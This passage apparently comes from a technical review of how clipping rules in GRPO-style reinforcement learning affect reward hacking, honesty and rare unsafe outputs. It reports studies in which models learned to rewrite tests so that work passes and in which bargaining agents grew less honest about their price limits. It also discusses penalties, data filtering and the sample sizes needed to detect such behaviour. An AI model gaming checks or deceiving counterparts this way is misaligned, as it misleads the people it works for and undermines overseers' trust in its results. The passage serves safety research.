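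Clipping uses only probabilities and advantages, so no clipping rule can offer that guarantee either. Training needs extra information about which accepted answers are wrong. When Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of the final responses were correct and 4.4% were hacks.

### GRPO and CISPO in a bargaining game

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to bargain over everyday goods. In each round, a buyer and a seller each name a price and send a message. They trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Each has a private limit, the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept, and in some games one side also knows the other's limit. The reward was the trained agent's share of the possible gain, with no term for honesty.

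The GRPO runs used symmetric clipping at 0.8 and 1.2, and the CISPO runs capped the weight at 5 with no lower bound. Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated the honesty of each agent's claims about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for openness even against the agent's own interest. The table shows the change in the average rating after training.

| Trained agent | What it knew | GRPO | CISPO |
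|---|---|---|---|
| buyer | both limits | −0.345 | −0.356 |
| buyer | only its own limit | −0.219 | −0.197 |
| seller | both limits | −0.438 | −0.716 |
| seller | only its own limit | −0.738 | −0.847 |

Honesty fell under both CISPO and GRPO. For buyers, the choice of rule made almost no difference, and a direct comparison of the two trained buyers on the same games found no significant gap in honesty. Sellers became less honest under CISPO than under GRPO. When a single model learned both roles by playing against itself, its honesty as a seller also fell more under CISPO (0.43) than under GRPO (0.24).

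The seller results are weak evidence that keeping every token's gradient makes a model more deceptive, because the CISPO seller also changed more in other ways. It raised prices further, to an average above the most the buyer was willing to pay, and lost more deals. Its lower honesty may be part of a larger overall change in the policy. Batch size may also have differed, since an appendix refers to the least honest trained variant as "CISPO-largebatch". Each figure describes one selected checkpoint, so the gap could also partly reflect luck in training.

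The main runs replaced each reward with its rank within the group before computing advantages. In another experiment, the researchers trained buyers on the raw rewards instead. Honesty then fell by 0.301 under GRPO and 0.175 under CISPO, reversing the order from the main runs. Changing the reward scaling therefore affected the CISPO buyer more than the choice between GRPO and CISPO did in the main runs.

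These results are also weak evidence about rare behaviour. Before training, agents that knew both limits already scored about 2, the rating for withholding information without lying. An average rating can fall because mildly misleading claims become more common, even if outright lies do not. Counting only the lies would be difficult with this method because the language models used as judges had different thresholds for classifying a misleading claim as a lie, although their ratings largely agreed on which trained models were more honest overall.

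### Repairing the clip in image models

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a properly working clip can restrain reward hacking, but the evidence comes from image models that turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. Under GRPO, the reward kept rising while the images got worse in quality and matched their prompts less closely.

They traced part of the problem to the probability ratio. Each step in these models adds Gaussian noise to a predicted image, so the ratio compares two bell curves. If training has shifted the prediction by Δμ and the noise has standard deviation s, the average log-ratio is

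−‖Δμ‖² / (2s²).

This is always negative, so the typical ratio is below 1. Steps from good images seldom reached the upper limit, so clipping rarely stopped updates that made those steps more likely. The lower limit still stopped many updates that made steps from bad images less likely. The spread of the ratios also varied from step to step, so one pair of limits was too loose at some steps and too tight at others.

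GRPO-Guard adds back the missing amount and rescales the log-ratio, which centres it on zero and makes its spread more even. With this correction, independent quality measures stayed stable at a similar reward. The method also changes how much each step contributes to the gradient, so clipping alone may not explain the improvement.

The same repair probably would not help a language model. The average log-ratio is also negative for text, because under the sampling policy it always equals minus the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. But in text the upper limit takes effect, mostly on rare tokens whose probability has jumped, so text lacks the fault that GRPO-Guard repairs. The correction also relies on the formula for a bell curve, which has no equivalent for a choice among 100,000 separate tokens.

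If restoring an upper limit reduced over-optimisation in image models, removing one from a language model could increase it. This inference rests on analogy, but it would be consistent with the reward hacking that Qi and colleagues reported for DPPO with a preference reward.

### When the reward penalises the unsafe answer

If the score depends only on safety and all the sampled responses to a prompt are safe, every advantage is zero. Unsafe answers then keep their small probability on that prompt, unless training on other prompts changes it.

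When the unsafe answer does appear, the lower limit restricts how far the probability of its deciding token can fall in each round. If the limit of 0.8 held exactly and the token reached it every round, the probability would take 21 rounds to drop from 0.01 to 0.0001, since 0.8²¹ is just under 0.01. Clip-higher has the same lower limit, so the drop would take just as long.

The next table continues the earlier example of 16 downward pushes per round, in which the ratio can overshoot its limit, over several rounds.

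| Rule | Weight once the ratio is below 0.8 | Probability after one round, from 0.01 | Rounds to fall below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| symmetric clipping or clip-higher | 0 | 0.0070 | 13 |
| CISPO with no floor, or DPPO | the ratio | 0.0023 | 4 |
| GPPO | 0.8 | 0.0008 | 2 |

Under GSPO, a short unsafe reply would be much harder to remove than a long one, because a single limit on change covers the whole response. If updates kept exactly to Zheng and colleagues' limits and only the deciding token changed, the same fall would take 16 rounds in a response of 1,000 tokens and 154 rounds in a response of 100 tokens. All these figures are inferred from the formulas, and changes to other tokens in the same response could alter them a lot.

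They also assume that the unsafe answer appears in every round, which becomes less likely as training succeeds. Suppose each round has 1,600 rollouts in which the answer could appear, and its probability falls by 20% only in rounds where it does appear. The probability would then take about 41 rounds on average to fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, instead of 21. Falling to 0.000001 would take about another 2,700 rounds.

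Looser limits help less with rare unsafe answers than the table suggests. An unsafe answer with a probability of 0.0001 usually appears at most once in a round of 1,600 rollouts. If the system uses each rollout for only one update, clipping is unlikely to reduce that update's effect. As the only failure among 16 responses, the answer has an advantage of −3.9, and one update at the same step size would more than halve the probability of its deciding token, from 0.01 to about 0.0047. The lower limit matters mainly when the system reuses each rollout many times, or when the unsafe answer is still common enough to appear repeatedly.

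Loosening it can also make entropy collapse, as happened when Qi and colleagues removed only the lower limit for rare tokens.

### Side effects of a penalty

Penalising one unsafe answer can also lower the probability of others that the model never generated, through the squeezing effect that Huo and colleagues examined. This effect is harmful when it narrows the range of solutions in mathematics, but useful when the most likely response is a safe refusal.

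For example, a model might open with a refusal with probability 0.98 and with each of two unsafe openings with probability 0.01. If only the first unsafe opening appears in a rollout, one update with ηA = −0.1 lowers its probability to about 0.0082. The second falls to about 0.0091 without having been sampled, because the refusal gains the most. Unsampled unsafe openings become rarer in this way only where the safe response already dominates, and only if they compete with the sampled opening in the same context.

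Raising the upper clipping limit, known as clip-higher, may make rare unsafe completions more common. It tends to keep entropy up, which leaves more probability on unlikely openings. Some of these could be unsafe openings that the reward never penalised because the model never wrote them during training. A model that gives more varied solutions to mathematics problems might therefore also give a wider range of rare bad answers. This is an inference, since the experiments with clip-higher measured entropy and accuracy and did not count unsafe completions.

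Even a small penalty can reduce hacking. Khalifa and colleagues deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 that a hack would otherwise earn. All three deductions brought the hacking rate below 20%, though larger ones worked better, and the model's honest success rate recovered. The effect carried over to other programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, where the share of passing solutions that were hacks fell from 38% without a penalty to 15% as the penalty increased.

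Even with the largest deduction, a hack still earns 0.25, which is more than the zero for an honest failure. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, if one of eight responses is a hack and the other seven fail, the hack's advantage is 2.65 whether it earns 1 or 0.25 (leaving aside the small reward for correct formatting). The hack's advantage becomes negative only when at least two of the other responses solve the problem honestly. On problems that the model can't yet solve, training continues to reward the hack as much as it would without the deduction, which may be one reason why some hacking survived.

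The most effective remedy in *Countdown-Code* was to remove the hacks from the imitation data before reinforcement learning began. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout the run, and the honest success rate reached about 78%, the highest of any version. With almost no hacks in the rollouts, GRPO had little hacking to reinforce, so there was little growth in hacking for any clipping rule to slow.

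### How many samples would show a difference?

A test can miss a rare behaviour that later appears in training. If the true rate of unsafe completions is p, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent samples is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. Seeing none therefore rules out rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a rate just below 0.1% is still possible. At that rate, a million requests would produce about 1,000 unsafe answers.

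Training draws more samples from a model than most tests do. Khalifa and colleagues used 32 prompts per step with 8 rollouts each, or 25,600 rollouts in 100 steps. An exploit with a rate of 0.1% would appear about 26 times, even if its rate never rose during training. An exploit can therefore look absent in tests before training and still be common enough for reinforcement learning to pick up.

Comparing two clipping rules takes more data than testing one model. Suppose 0.1% of completions are unsafe under one rule and 0.05% under another. With 3,000 samples from each model, a tester would expect three unsafe completions from the first and one or two from the second, too few to tell the rules apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need about 47,000 samples from each.

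Drawing that many samples is feasible for short answers. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 samples for each of 992 problems, about a million in total, to measure how often their models hacked before training. Training would take more compute. Models trained repeatedly with the same recipe began hacking at quite different steps, so a fair comparison of clipping rules would need many trained models for each rule.

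How a tester draws samples also affects the count. In *Countdown-Code*, the model that had learned to rewrite the test did so 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most probable token and 85.0% of the time under ordinary sampling. For a rare behaviour, always choosing the most probable token lowers the count instead. The count also depends on the prompts. Three thousand samples from 30 prompts cover only 30 situations and could miss an unsafe answer that depends on a particular wording.
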